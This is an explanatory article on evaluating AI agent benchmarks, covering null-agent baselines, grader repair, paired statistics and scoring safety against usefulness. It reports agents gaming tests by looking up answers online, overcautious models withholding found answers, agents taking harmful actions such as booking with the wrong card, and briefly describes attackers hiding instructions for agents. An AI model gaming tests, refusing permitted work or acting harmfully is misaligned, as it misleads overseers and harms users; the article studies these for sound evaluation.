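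A near-miss that passes shows that the grader is too lenient. It doesn't show how easily an unskilled agent would pass, because a near-miss contains almost the whole solution and so isn't a trivial baseline. Harmless variations of the reference solution test whether the grader is too strict, and no τ²-bench task rejected any of them.

The reference check can also pass an unfair task. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, warns that whoever writes a task already knows the answer, so the reference solution may go straight to a fault that no agent could identify from the instructions. Snorkel AI's reviewer found a few Terminal-Bench tasks that had passed every check but could not be solved as written, for example because the time limit was too short.

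### Repair, remove or report

Once a baseline has passed a task, someone has to find out why. The answer usually points to the remedy:

| Why the baseline passed | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The task needs action, but the grader accepts the starting state | Repair the grader |
| Refusing is right, and the agent should also explain why | Check the explanation as well |
| Leaving things alone is right, and nothing else can be checked | Keep the task and report it separately |
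| The task has no clear correct outcome | Rewrite or remove it |

The agents' own passes are worth inspecting in the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to help search the records of agents' runs on four tests. They found agents that looked up a test's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found a leak that the scores alone had not revealed. One agent design for τ-bench's airline tasks had access to test data, and they dropped its results.

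Repairing a benchmark makes old and new scores hard to compare. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every current model family solved them in all five attempts. Its version numbers now distinguish changes to the tasks or the agents' working conditions, which require running the agents again, from changes to the grader alone, which require only regrading the stored results. Evaluators should rerun or regrade a null agent in the same way, because a repair can open a new loophole.

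Repairs can also raise scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that most of the agents it retested did better on version 2.1 than on 2.0, and the largest gain was 12.1%. The repairs fixed problems such as outdated software and too little computing power, which had made some tasks harder than intended.

### Two agents and 100 tasks

Suppose a customer-service test has 100 tasks and a null agent passes 20 of them, because the right response is to leave the database alone. The test compares two agents:

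| Agent | 20 tasks that the null agent passes | Other 80 tasks | Total | Total minus the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| A | 18 (90%) | 32 (40%) | 50 | 30 |
| B | 5 (25%) | 40 (50%) | 45 | 25 |

Agent A leads 50 to 45 overall, but B leads 50% to 40% on tasks that require action. B's weakness is that it changed the database in 15 of the 20 tasks where it should have made no changes.

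Subtracting the floor from the totals hides all this. It takes 20 points from both agents, so A still leads by five. The normalised score has the same fault, giving A 30/80, or 37.5%, and B 25/80, or 31.3%. Subtraction assumes that every agent passes the 20 tasks the null agent passes, but B passed only five of them. B's normalised score is its 50% success rate on tasks that need action, minus 15/80 for the 15 tasks that it failed and the null agent passed.

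A's 18 passes could mean that A knows when to refuse, or just that it often does nothing. Its 48 failures on the other 80 tasks can help to decide which. If A left the database untouched in nearly all of those failures, inactivity is a plausible explanation for many of its passes. If it usually made changes, even wrong ones, its restraint in the first group is better evidence that it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

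Which agent is better for an airline depends on what its customers request and how much damage needless changes do. If the success rates carry over, B handles more requests correctly only if fewer than about 13% of them call for no change. To account for damage, suppose each completed request earns one point, each needless change loses c points, and other failures score zero. A then scores 32 − 2c and B scores 40 − 15c, so B is better if c is below about 0.6. If c is above about 2.7, B's score is negative, and the airline would be better off with the null agent than with B.

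### How large a lead is convincing?

Both agents attempted the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare them task by task. Only the tasks on which they differ provide evidence about which is better. If only A passes a of the n tasks and only B passes b of them, B's lead is (b − a)/n, with a standard error of

√(a + b − (b − a)²/n) / n.

The lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Here are two patterns that would both produce 32 and 40 passes on the 80 tasks that need action:

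| | Agents often differ | Agents mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 24 | 31 |
| Only A passes | 8 | 1 |
| Only B passes | 16 | 9 |
| Neither passes | 32 | 39 |
| B's lead | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval | −2 to 22 points | 3 to 17 points |

In the first pattern, B's lead could easily be luck, while in the second it is fairly convincing. The totals are identical, so readers can't tell which pattern holds unless the evaluator publishes results for each task. Separate intervals for the two agents don't help, because in both cases they overlap, running from 29% to 51% for A and from 39% to 61% for B.

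B's tendency to act needlessly is much clearer, even though the evidence comes from just 20 tasks. A passed 18 of them and B passed 5, so A passed at least 13 that B failed, and B passed at most two that A failed. If the agents were equally good at these tasks, a gap that large would appear less than once in 400 comparisons. A's overall lead of five tasks could be luck under either pattern.

For scores that aren't simply pass or fail, evaluators can calculate an interval with the bootstrap. It draws many new samples from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score for each sample. The interval is the middle 95% of these scores. Sonthalia and colleagues drew 2,000 such samples from 1,000 questions to estimate how well each model does when it answers every question individually. To compare two models, an evaluator should draw the same questions for both and calculate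 the difference in their scores for each sample, which keeps the comparison paired.

This kind of interval accounts only for chance in which questions the test contains. In the same study, 48 of the 60 agent runs scored below the interval for their model's individual answers. The general pattern is convincing, but two runs per model and task are too few to show how much one agent's result varies from run to run.

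A null agent does the same thing every time, so one run is enough if the environment and grader are also deterministic. A random policy needs many runs, because even after 60 failures in 60 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. If evaluators try several baselines and keep the strongest, they should rerun it on new episodes.

Averages can also hide an agent's worst runs. ComtradeBench generates its data and faults from a number called a seed, so every agent can face the same conditions. With the corrected grader, GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average of eight models, but its worst run scored zero, the same as an empty submission. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

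### Safety scores that reward doing nothing

A test that scores an agent only by the harm it avoids gives the null agent full marks, so a safety score needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness. AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, reports both how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. No attack succeeds against a null agent, but it completes no tasks, so the two scores together distinguish it from an assistant that is both safe and useful.

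Two figures also make it possible to work out what an agent would score if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose it refuses every request with the same probability q and carries out the rest perfectly. It then refuses a share q of the harmful requests and completes a share 1 − q of the harmless ones. The two shares add up to 1, whatever q is. The amount by which they exceed 1 is therefore a simple measure of how well an agent discriminates:

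| Agent | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests completed | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Cautious agent | 95% | 30% | 0.25 |
| More balanced agent | 80% | 85% | 0.65 |

A ranking by harm avoided would put the agent that refuses everything first and the more balanced agent third, although the balanced agent discriminates best. The last column gives both kinds of error the same weight, so it doesn't settle which agent to deploy. If a single harmful action could be disastrous, the cautious agent may be the better choice. Publishing both shares lets readers apply their own weights.

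Scoring usefulness alone has the opposite fault, because it can miss harmful actions. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and they note that evaluations rarely detect or penalise such actions. They also describe AssistantBench, a web-research test that tells agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even after finding the right information, which lowered their accuracy. A low score on this test may reflect caution rather than poor research, and reporting wrong answers separately from missing ones would distinguish the two.

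Refusals can also disappear from the results when developers remove tasks from a test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because of refusals. That is reasonable in a test of technical ability, but in a test of safety and usefulness those refusals would be part of the result.

### What the remedies cost

Randomising a task is the usual defence against memorised sequences, but it can change what the task measures. SMACv2, for example, requires agents to command many different StarCraft armies instead of one. Giving decisions back to the model has a similar side effect. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues did so in ComtradeBench, the model also had to write out all the cleaned records itself, so a score of zero did not necessarily mean it had made bad decisions. Evaluators who also keep the original version can at least see how much the change affected the scores.

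Removing every task that a null agent passes would lower the floor to zero, but the test would no longer measure whether agents refuse when they should. Strictly applying the checklist's item on trivial changes could lead evaluators to remove these tasks, since the correct final state of a refusal task is its starting state. Pairing tasks is a better solution. For example, one customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, another asks for a refund on a refundable one, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. The null agent fails every pair, and so does a program that grants every refund. An agent that refuses at random with probability q and otherwise acts correctly passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter.

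Finally, a weak baseline can make a weak result look impressive. Every agent on the results list for version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench beat the null agent's zero, with pass rates between 5.1% and 34.4%, but this shows little more than that each could finish some of the work. Random play is a similarly weak baseline in most strategy games. It is more informative to compare an agent with the strongest program that still lacks the claimed competence, such as the fixed script in Sonthalia and colleagues' study or the rule-based program that nearly matched the leading models on the original ComtradeBench. These programs take more effort to build than a null agent, but a buyer has little reason to pay for an agent that can't beat them.
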